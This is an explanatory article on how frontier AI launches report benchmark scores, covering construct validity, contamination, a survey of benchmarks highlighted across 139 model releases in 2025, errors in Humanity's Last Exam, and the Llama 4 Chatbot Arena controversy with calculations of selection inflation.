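# Benchmark scores, practical usefulness and disclosure in frontier AI launches

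## What a model launch publishes and how a benchmark score is produced

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time; laws define the category by the amount of computation used in training. When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google launches one, it publishes the model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. The company usually also publishes a document on the model's evaluations and risks. Critics say that companies pursue scores at the expense of usefulness, and that the risk documents come late or leave out what a reader needs. Usefulness here means how much a model improves its users' work or decisions, after accounting for the effort of checking and correcting its output.

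Dean Valentine (2025) made the first complaint as a customer, in *On Recent AI Model Progress*, an essay that became widely known on the forum LessWrong as *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit*. He had co-founded ZeroPath, a start-up whose software looks for security flaws in code. In 2024 his team replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in parts of the product and immediately saw a large improvement. The team then tried nearly every major release whose developer claimed progress. Two later versions of Claude brought small gains. No other new model made a significant difference to the company's internal tests or to its developers' ability to find bugs, although public scores kept rising. Most of the other start-up founders he spoke to had the same experience. He concluded that the gains companies reported were "not reflective of economic usefulness or generality".

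That verdict was on the models of early 2025, and it has not held up well in his own field. In the LessWrong comment thread *Are the AI labs just cheating?*, a reader later asked whether his experience had changed since Claude Opus 4.5. The reply, apparently from Valentine himself, was "Completely different". Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, told reporters that the improvement became noticeable in early 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that the security firm Forescout tested 50 models and found that all of them could complete basic vulnerability research, which 55% of models had failed a year earlier.

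Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell security products, and it still supports part of Valentine's point. Palo Alto Networks still needed extensive human expertise to get its results (Axios, *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities*, 2026). PentesterLab (2026) described a team whose bot produced about 80% false alarms, falling to about 60% after the team added a second agent to disprove the first one's findings. Walker (2026), who works at Valentine's company, argued in *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test* that the harness matters more than the model. A harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model during a test or in a product: prompts, tools, memory and retries. Walker pointed out that a scanner running Anthropic's Mythos model found one minor bug in curl, while ZeroPath had earlier helped fix nearly 170. The comparison is weak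 because those bugs had already been fixed when Mythos scanned the code.

### The documents and their readers

The launch announcement is the public post or press release that presents a new model, mainly to customers and journalists. It normally contains a table comparing the model's scores with those of its predecessor and its rivals. People who build products on these models, as Valentine does, use such tables to decide which releases to try. The system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document in which a developer reports a model's evaluations, risks and safeguards to researchers, regulators and technical customers. Sometimes there is also a report from a third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests the model. Other researchers and policymakers use this report to check the developer's account.

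*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a forerunner of the system card: a one- or two-page record, published with every released model, of its intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. Its worked examples were a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. Meta published a "system card" in February 2022, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* applied the idea to a frontier model in 2023, covering usage policies and monitoring as well as the model itself. It ran to 60 pages, according to a reader in the LessWrong thread *GPT-4*.

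The GPT-4 card included a preliminary assessment by an outside non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help. OpenAI reported the conclusion that it probably could not yet do so. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety.

Mitchell and colleagues had hoped for a wide readership, from engineers to people affected by a model's decisions. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that such documents suit practitioners and regulators better than those affected. Researchers do use them. In *OpenAI: GPT-4*, a transparency scoring sheet from Stanford CRFM, university assessors gave OpenAI a point for disclosing how it curated its data because one section of the system card explained it. But the developer Willison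 (2025) found that the addendum for GPT-5.1 reported results on an internal test called "Production Benchmarks" with almost no information about what the test contained beyond the names of its categories. Researchers have since surveyed what companies' announcements report and proposed templates for fuller disclosure.

### From task set to headline

In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI reports that people preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of prompts. This score is easy to trace because OpenAI explained in a footnote how it produced it.

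The developer first chooses the tasks. OpenAI, for example, took 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT or to its programming interface, and removed those with personal information. Such prompts resemble real use more closely than a public question set does, but outsiders can rerun a test that uses a public set. With public sets, the developer also chooses which of the many available to report.

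The score also depends on the harness, which includes any tools the model can use. OpenAI's footnote mentions no tools, and they may matter little on a test of short written answers. They matter more in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, whose creators gave their model a calculator. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends including such tools in the benchmark itself, because otherwise two developers can report different scores for equally able models.

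The developer also decides how many attempts a model gets. OpenAI sampled one response from each model. Suppose a model solves a problem on 30% of tries. If it gets five independent tries and only one has to be right, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The higher figure is informative if the user can easily recognise the right answer, but 30% is the relevant number for someone who asks once and has to rely on the reply.

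A person or a program then grades the answers. OpenAI showed human labellers responses in random order, without saying which model had written each one, and asked which response the user would have wanted. Most benchmarks use exact matching, in which a program compares the answer with a key. This is cheaper than using human labellers, but it can mark a correct answer wrong if the format is unexpected. Some developers use another language model as the grader.

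The way results are averaged can change a score considerably. In OpenAI's figure each prompt counts once, so common kinds of request weigh more than rare ones. If a model answers 90 of 100 easy questions and 10 of 20 hard ones correctly, it scores 83% when every question counts equally and 70% when the easy and hard sets count equally.

The last choice is which model to compare against. GPT-4 won on 70.2% of prompts against one version of the older model, but on 61.1% against another, GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 5,214 prompts, the margin of sampling error is about 1.3 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of wins and n the number of prompts). That is too small to explain the nine-point gap, but the choice of opponent can explain it. OpenAI printed both figures in the card, though headlines usually give only one.

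### How a score can mislead

A developer can document every one of these steps and still publish a misleading score. What to do about it depends on the cause.

Sometimes the test is faulty because the answer key contains errors or the grading program rejects good answers. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require a structured output format such as JSON, so a model can lose points for a misplaced bracket on a test meant to measure something else. A deeper fault is a lack of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for this fault in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by ranking 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that rankings from two bias benchmarks should be closer to each other than to rankings from tests of something else. BBQ, a well-known test of social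 bias, failed this check because its accuracy ranking was closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests.

Agreement between rankings cannot prove what BBQ measures, and Desai and colleagues say only that it may measure reasoning. The question matters for launches because BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report for commercial models. The labels on capability tests were also unreliable. For example, a "reasoning" test and a "knowledge" test often ranked models as similarly as two tests with the same label did, so a table with a row for each may give less separate information than it appears to.

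In other cases the test is sound, but the developer has fitted the model to it. The crudest form of this is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. Models did significantly worse when researchers gave them new questions similar to those in GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. Valentine suspected that outright cheating explained part of the rise in scores. A commenter who claimed to work at Google DeepMind replied that the company has several safeguards against contamination and does not intentionally train on test data. The commenter admitted that the safeguards are imperfect, since papers and blog posts reproduce test questions without marking them.

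This commenter also conceded that the company does "hill climb on notable benchmarks", which means repeatedly changing a model and keeping the changes that raise the score. Even if no test questions leak, this can spoil a benchmark through Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise for it. Valentine's comparison with Raven's matrices, a human intelligence test, illustrates this. A high score is informative about a person partly because people do not train for the test. If schools drilled children on the puzzles for years, scores would rise and employers would learn less from them. The usual defence against both leaks and optimisation is to keep some questions secret or to write new ones.

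Some evidence suggests that fitting was not the main explanation for what Valentine saw. Another commenter pointed to Kagi, a subscription search engine that says it keeps its own test questions offline. Its February 2025 ranking looked much like the public ones, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 69%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 53% and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 44%. Newer models were apparently improving on questions they had not seen.

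Kagi's questions, however, were short and self-contained. The remaining possibility is that the test is sound and the model has earned its score, but users need something else. Valentine observed that most benchmarks consist of puzzles that a model can read and solve in a few hundred tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). His product required a model to find its way around a body of code too large to read at once and work out what the application was supposed to protect. His customers, overworked security engineers, wanted to hear only about flaws that an attacker could exploit in live services, but the models kept reporting potential problems even when he explained this to them. A better mathematics exam would not have revealed any of this. A commenter who ran evaluations at OpenAI nearly agreed with Valentine on the facts but disputed his choice of word and proposed "narrow".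 The commenter said the evidence of large gains in mathematics and tightly scoped coding was overwhelming, while the public evidence for broader tasks was weaker.

### How carefully researchers build benchmarks

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute led the largest check on these problems, a review by Bean and colleagues. The team started with 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" together with "LLM" (large language model) or "language model". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then discarded off-topic articles, leaving 522. The team had compared the model's decisions with human ones on 50 articles and judged the agreement good. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the 522, accepted 445, and filled in a questionnaire on what each benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its creators'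 claims about it.

Of the articles, 78% defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About half of the articles gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A score table without error margins doesn't show how uncertain the ranking of two models is. Suppose one model gets 80% and another 83% on a test of 200 questions. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is almost four percentage points, which is larger than the difference itself, so the order of the two models could easily reverse on a fresh set of questions.

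The review's coding depended partly on reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers read the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which appear in launch tables. The 16% therefore describes academic articles that introduce benchmarks, and companies' practice at launch could be better or worse.

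### The case for benchmarks

Despite these faults, benchmarks do several things that are hard to do otherwise. They take little labor to run at scale. Desai and colleagues could run 53 models through 56 tests, nearly 3,000 combinations, because software did the grading. Others can repeat a public test and catch a mistake or an exaggeration. Since every model faces the same questions, a buyer can compare products from different companies, provided that the harness and the number of attempts are also the same.

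The obvious alternative is to ask people who use the models, but their impressions are biased too. Thane Ruthenis, a sceptic about AI progress, argued in *A Bear Case* (2025) that a developer can make a model seem smarter by giving it a more appealing personality. He suspected that this explained much of the affection for one version of Claude, and he had at first overrated OpenAI's Deep Research because its summaries were pleasant to read. Users can also underrate a model. Commenters asked Valentine whether his harness, built around earlier models, was holding newer ones back. Another developer in the same field confirmed his observations but could not tell whether OpenAI's reasoning models lacked the ability or needed different prompts.

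Valentine's evidence included his impressions and an internal benchmark that his company had built around the work its customers paid for.

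## What 139 model releases of 2025 chose to report

A buyer without such a test has to start from the scores that developers publish. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. It lists 231 benchmarks, most of which only one developer used. It concludes that highlighted benchmarks serve less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" with which companies tell a story of progress. The counts support the complaint that announcements are hard to compare, but are weaker evidence about why developers choose particular benchmarks.

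### How the authors collected and sorted the benchmarks

The paper covers 11 developers, chosen because they appeared in Stanford's annual AI Index and their models did well on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. Seven are American or European (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). The data come from reading each launch announcement by hand. According to the notes to *Benchmarking-Cultures-25*, the dataset released with the paper, a benchmark counted only if the developer named it and gave a score in a main table or figure. Twenty-seven of the 139 announcements highlighted no benchmark.

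Developers often launch one model in several sizes. The study recorded each size but treated all sizes of a model as one release in its analysis. Its percentages are consistent with a total of 94 releases, presumably the number left after merging sizes and excluding announcements without benchmarks.

They then sorted the benchmarks into 22 categories, such as coding, factuality and translation, based on how each benchmark's creators described it. A benchmark could belong to several categories. The categories let them check whether a developer presented a benchmark as evidence of something its creators had not claimed to measure.

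Some companies release far more models than others, so a simple count of releases would favour the tests those companies report. The ranking therefore uses a geometric mean, √(d × r), where d is the number of developers that highlighted a benchmark and r is the number of releases that did. A test that only one company reports, in 16 releases, gets a popularity score of √(1 × 16) = 4. A test that eight companies each report once gets √(8 × 8) = 8, although it appears in half as many releases.

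### Few shared tests

Developers highlighted AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition, in 46.8% of releases, more than any other benchmark. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search, came second, and the programming test LiveCodeBench came third. The tenth most highlighted benchmark appeared in 24.5% of releases and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's releases, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release.

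Even the most common test, AIME 2025, is therefore often missing from at least one of two announcements that a buyer compares. If each announcement has a 46.8% chance of including it, independently of the other, both include it only about 22% of the time. Comparing models from different groups can be harder, because the groups favor different tests. MMMU, which tests college-level questions that combine text and images, was the second most reported test among Western developers but the thirtieth among Chinese ones. LiveCodeBench was the most reported test for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but the fourteenth for closed ones.

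The percentages make the fragmentation look worse than it would to a reader of announcements, because a benchmark that appeared once counts as much as AIME 2025. In the paper's distribution, 89 benchmarks appeared in one release, 31 in two, 29 in three, 17 in four, 16 in five and 49 in at least six. That makes at least 680 mentions, of which the benchmarks that appeared only once account for at most 13%. Readers can also use the rivals' scores in an announcement to compare models on a benchmark that only one developer uses, although that developer chose the benchmark.

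Developers also disagreed about what the shared tests measure. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it labelled it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and Alibaba sometimes listed it under "text". xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Some of these differences are harmless, since hard programming problems do require reasoning, and Desai and colleagues found that the usual labels separate tests poorly. "Cost-efficient Intelligence" is harder to defend because readers could not guess from it that the test involves writing code.

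### Who makes the tests

Companies employed 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors and universities 39.0%. For benchmarks released in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. The industry share differed more among benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, at 52.3% overall and 64.5% for those released in 2025. Baack and colleagues interpret this as a growing role for industry. That may be right, but they compared new benchmarks with all those in use during a single year, and the older academic benchmarks still in use may not be typical of their time.

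Thirty-six of the benchmarks, or about one in six, came wholly or partly from a developer that reported its own model's score on them. OpenAI highlighted ten that it had created. Nineteen of the 36 (52.8%) date from 2025, compared with 28.1% of all the benchmarks.

A company that writes its own test can favour what its model does well, even unintentionally. But it also knows better than most academics what its customers ask for. OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, grades answers to health questions, which are closer to an ordinary user's needs than competition mathematics. An in-house test deserves more suspicion when outsiders cannot see the questions or rerun it, as with the "Production Benchmarks" that Willison complained about.

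### Humanity's Last Exam after the errors came out

Known faults in a benchmark seem to have had little effect on its use. The clearest case is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed. According to the University of Sydney (2026), one question requires a translation of ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone, and another is about the tendons that a particular hummingbird bone supports. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) write in *Humanity's Last Exam* that they rejected questions that existing models could already answer and sent the rest to reviewers.

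That filter keeps a test difficult, but it also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and models can solve 90% of the sound ones. The filter removes 855 sound questions and leaves 95. It removes almost none of the faulty ones, because a correct answer doesn't match the key and is marked wrong. About a third of the remaining questions would be faulty, up from 5%. Careful review could catch them afterwards, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

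In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for scientific research, used human review and AI analysis to check the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the official answers to 29% of them, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the exam, so these errors alone would affect only about 5% of it. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

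A later review, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found problems in the other subjects too. Experts examined all 2,500 questions, and models attempted each one as a cross-check. The experts accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689. The revisions ranged from correcting wrong answers to fixing notation. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. The reviewers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models are also scored on this exam, so an independent repeat would make the figures more convincing.

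According to Baack and colleagues, more than 60% of the mentions of the exam in the year's launch announcements came after FutureHouse's report. That share is not very surprising, because the exam appeared in late January and an even spread of mentions over the rest of 2025 would have put roughly half of them after the report. A new test also takes time to catch on. Still, there is no sign that developers stopped using the exam. They had some reason to keep it, since buyers want to compare a new model with older ones on the same questions, and errors in the answer key lower every model's score. But the errors may not lower all scores equally, and developers could have kept the exam and mentioned the errors in a note.

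### What people use the models for

Nine of the fifteen most popular tests include mathematics, and four test nothing else. (Baack and colleagues count ten that include it, but one is GPQA Diamond, which by their own breakdown consists of chemistry, physics and biology.) Mathematics is the largest subject in Humanity's Last Exam, at 41% of the questions.

People use chatbots for other things. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and used a language model to sort one message from each by topic, so that no person read them. Most of the research team worked at OpenAI. By mid-2025, about 29% of messages were requests for practical guidance, such as tutoring or a training plan, about 24% were for information, and about 24% were for help with writing. Over the whole period, programming accounted for 4.2%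 of messages and mathematical calculation for 3%. Writing was the most common use at work, and two thirds of all writing requests were to edit, criticise, translate or summarise text the user had supplied.

Reiter had already objected, in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* (2025), that optimising models for mathematics and exam-style science means optimising them for things few people want. He works on AI that supports patients, where models often produce upsetting or inappropriate text. He thought OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had improved in this respect, but a journalist suggested to him that the improvement mattered less because no standard benchmark measured it. Reiter called this reasoning circular because people treat a skill as unimportant when there is little interest in measuring it, and then see even less reason to build a test for it.

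The ChatGPT figures overstate the mismatch for paying businesses. Chatterji and colleagues covered only consumer plans, and suspected that much programming had moved to tools outside ChatGPT. They cite research in which programming made up 33% of work-related conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Reiter exempts software tests from his complaint about the subjects tested, although he thinks they cover only part of the job. Tutoring makes up about 10% of all ChatGPT messages, and some of it must involve mathematics. A mathematics score could also be useful to someone who never asks a mathematical question if it predicted performance on other tasks, but the popularity of these tests does not show that it does.

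Justin Miller and Wenjia Tang compared what people use AI for with what benchmarks test, as Miller describes in the University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?*. They drew on a survey of over 18,000 Danish workers and a dataset of more than four million Claude prompts, and sorted the 100 most common tasks into six capabilities, though a task could need more than one. Technical assistance was the most frequent (65.1%), followed by reviewing work (58.9%). The others were generating content, summarising, finding information, and structuring data, such as converting a reference list to another citation style. They reported that, as of May 2025, no major benchmark tested reviewing work or structuring data.

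That was probably too absolute even then. Chatbot Arena users write their own prompts and can ask a model to improve a paragraph, and IFEval, one of the fifteen most popular tests in 2025, checks whether answers follow instructions, including formatting rules. GDPval, which tests models on producing finished professional work, came out in October 2025 and narrowed the gap further. But none of the 22 categories that Baack and colleagues used to classify the year's benchmarks covers reviewing or editing a user's text, so the larger of the two gaps remained at the end of 2025.

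Miller and Tang also named four existing tests that came closest to real use. Two came from developers. OpenAI made SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and Google made FACTS Grounding, which checks whether a model's answers stay faithful to a source document. A rule against developer-made benchmarks would have excluded both.

### Are highlighted benchmarks "narrative devices"?

Developers presented one programming test as evidence of coding ability, reasoning or low cost, depending on the launch. GPQA was designed for studying how people could supervise an AI whose answers even experts struggle to check, but companies now use it to advertise what their models know. MMMU and MMLU-Pro, two popular general-knowledge tests, are meant to track progress towards AI that matches skilled adults on a wide range of tasks. Baack and colleagues object, fairly, that neither paper shows that exam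 questions measure this.

The study could not determine why a company chose one test over another, because it relied on published announcements, without interviews or access to internal results. Differences between products could produce much of the same pattern. The 231 benchmarks include tests of image editing, speech translation, document search and operating an Android phone, as well as exams in Chinese. A company launching a speech model has no reason to report a score on AIME 2025. The headline figure of 63.2% pools every kind of model, and repeating the count for general-purpose text models alone would show how much of it remains.

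Baack and colleagues report that no highlighted benchmark addressed bias, potential harms or safety, but their study left out system cards, where companies usually put such results. The statement is also slightly too strong, because the study's classification has a category for the accuracy and safety of answers about health. One author assigned the categories and the other two reviewed them, so nobody knows how often independent coders would have agreed. This affects the findings about what the benchmarks test more than the counts of which benchmarks appeared where.

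Scores that developers measured but left out would be better evidence of storytelling. If a company reported a benchmark when a new model did well on it and dropped it when the model did badly, product differences would not explain the choice. Outsiders can look for this pattern by running the missing tests on publicly available models.

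## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena: choosing the best of many versions

Outsiders rarely see the scores that a developer measures before a launch but doesn't publish. The voting site Chatbot Arena gives a partial view of this testing, because companies try out unreleased models there under code names. In 2025 the site was at the centre of a dispute over Meta's Llama 4.

### The two Mavericks

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced two open-weight models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April. It reported an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. That put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and many users assumed the score belonged to the model they could download, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

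Meta had entered a different version, tuned for conversation. The Decoder (2025) reported that this version gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta labelled the version experimental, and Chatbot Arena did not specifically forbid customised models. But Meta had not pointed out that the result did not apply to the free model.

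LMArena, the team of Berkeley researchers that ran the site, responded on 8 April. In a statement that Willison reproduced, it said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the votes, promised new rules and added the downloadable Maverick to the site, where it came 32nd, according to The Decoder. But Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks that version 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release, on an index that combines many benchmarks.

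Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* recounts a more serious accusation against Meta. An anonymous writer, who claimed to have resigned over the matter, alleged that company leaders had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into Llama 4's training. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, called such claims "simply not true". The Arena result isn't evidence for or against the accusation, because Arena users write their own prompts and there is no answer key to leak.

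Less than four weeks after Meta advertised Maverick's Arena score, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a podcast interview that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that would rank near the top. Willison quoted the interview on 1 May. Zuckerberg said the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning. He also said many of these benchmarks were easy to game and unrepresentative of what normal people do with Meta's products.

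Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that "results were fudged a little bit", as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". His account is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, since a company can choose a different version for each test without training any of them on the answers.

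LeCun's wording suggests that the practice went beyond the Arena, but neither report names another benchmark. He also said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving to start a company based on a rival approach. Still, his statement is consistent with a Fortune (2026) report that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores.

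### How votes become a rating

Arena users vote without knowing which two models they are comparing, and they can also declare a tie. A simple win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rank players in sports and online games. It gives each model i a strength βᵢ and assumes that

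P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(βⱼ − βᵢ))

A program finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. It then multiplies them by a constant and adds a starting value so that they resemble chess Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a lead of d points has a winning probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of votes. In a table that Willison copied from the site on 17 April, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1439 points and the experimental Maverick had 1417. That 22-point lead corresponds to winning only about 53% of votes.

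Because such gaps are small, the site accounts for the margin of error when it ranks models. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. In the April table, four models with ratings from 1392 to 1407 shared second place.

The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly if a chain of comparisons with other models connects them. It also assumes that each model's votes are a fair sample of how it performs. This assumption fails if a developer tests many versions and the site publishes only the best-scoring one.

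### Counting the hidden versions

The main evidence on private testing comes from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined several sources covering 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers. The Arena's published data left out private tests, so from January to March 2025 they also ran a script on the site that prompted the anonymous models in 5,864 pairings to identify themselves.

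Using this method, they found 27 private versions from Meta in March alone, just before the Llama 4 launch, and another 16 on the Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard. They found none from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because a model can name the wrong maker, and 14 more models gave no usable answer. The period also covered Meta's launch, so companies that launched at other times may have tested more versions than the counts suggest.

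Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and explained that they began the study after noticing that Cohere's model, Aya Expanse, appeared less often than proprietary ones. They also published the code names they had counted so that developers could correct any mistakes. The Arena team also has a financial interest, because its company now earns money from AI developers.

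Singh and colleagues could not see how the private versions scored, so their study does not show that the experimental Maverick was the best of the 27 or that Meta chose it for its rating. But we can still calculate how much a developer would gain by choosing the highest-rated version.

### How much the best of 27 gains

Suppose that a developer tests N versions whose true ratings vary around an average with standard deviation q. Each measured rating also contains a random error, with standard deviation e, because the number of votes is limited. If both are normally distributed and independent, the measured ratings have standard deviation √(e² + q²). The highest of them will on average exceed the mean by

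c(N) × √(e² + q²)

where c(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two versions, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27.

Part of this lead is luck. Random error makes up a fraction e² / (e² + q²) of the variance in the measured ratings, and on average the same fraction of the winner's lead. Multiplying the two gives the amount by which the winner's score is too high:

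inflation = c(N) × e² / √(e² + q²)

The remainder, c(N) × q² / √(e² + q²), is a real advantage over the average version.

Willison's table gives an idea of the size of e. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 3,325 votes and a 95% confidence interval from 13 points below its rating to 10 above, which implies a standard error of about 6 points. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so an error of 10 points corresponds to roughly 1,100 votes. For 27 versions, the formulas give these results in rating points:

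| Measurement error (e) | Spread in true quality (q) | Inflation from luck | Real lead over the average version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 9 | 36 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 6 | 20 | 3 | 38 |

Luck matters most when the versions are nearly identical. When they differ a lot, the test mostly identifies the version that voters like best, which is what a developer would want.

Singh and colleagues tested the simplest case on the real site by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, so a gap of 17 is ordinary noise, as LMArena pointed out in its reply. But a developer who reports only the better of two scores gains about 6 points on average from that noise when e is 10. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B,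 scored 1059 and 1097. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so their true ratings probably differed, though it is unclear by how much.

The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is less convincing. The paper reports in one place that testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. The measured ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and 27 to produce the second. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that such figures depend on a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily. The simulated gain also includes any real difference in quality between versions.

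LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible, since the formula gives about 14 points for 50 identical versions with that many votes, and less if the versions differ. A model with an 11-point advantage would win 51.6% of votes against an otherwise equal opponent. That would rarely change which model a buyer should choose, but it could decide which company can claim first place.

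LMArena adds that the gain disappears as new votes come in. This is also right for the part of the gain due to luck, since the errors in new votes are unrelated to the choice of model. If the old votes stay in the calculation, the inflation halves once there are as many new votes as old ones.

Most of the difference between the rating of the experimental Llama 4 Maverick and that of the released model, which placed 32nd, must have come from tuning rather than luck. Even if Meta had chosen the best of 27 identical versions with an error of 10 points, the choice would have inflated the rating by only 20 points. Subtracting them leaves 1397, one point below GPT-4.5, which shared second place in the April table. New votes would have measured the experimental version more precisely and confirmed the difference, but they would not have solved the problem, because people who downloaded Maverick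 got a different model.

LMArena also argues that any sizeable gain has to come from real improvements to a model, and that helping companies find their best version is good for everyone. This holds if the company releases that version and its users want what Arena voters want. According to Singh and colleagues, developers are overrepresented among the site's users, and the site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out many long documents. One released sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek but none that mentioned Chaucer.

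### Unequal access to the votes and prompts

Private testing also gives a company data. A developer that connects its model directly to the site receives every prompt users send to that model. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers often has to rely on public data or request a 20% sample. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%. They estimate that 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

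LMArena replied that its official statistics put open models at 40.9%, and accused the researchers of leaving out models such as Llama. Much of this disagreement is about labels, because the two open categories in the paper add up to 38.6%. The differences between individual developers are harder to dismiss. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of pairings, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. LMArena said that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. That is reasonable for a public website, but it also gives the leading companies more data.

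Recent prompts are useful to developers partly because some of them recur. In the data that Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Memorising old prompts would therefore help only a little, but a developer can also learn from the data what kinds of question and answer are popular.

To estimate the value of this data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data, and the amount of training was the same each time. They used GPT-4o to judge each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, 500 difficult prompts that LMArena had selected from its site. The Cohere model's win rate rose from 23.5% without Arena data to 42.7% at the 30% share and 49.9% at the 70% share. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test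 of general knowledge, hardly changed: 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

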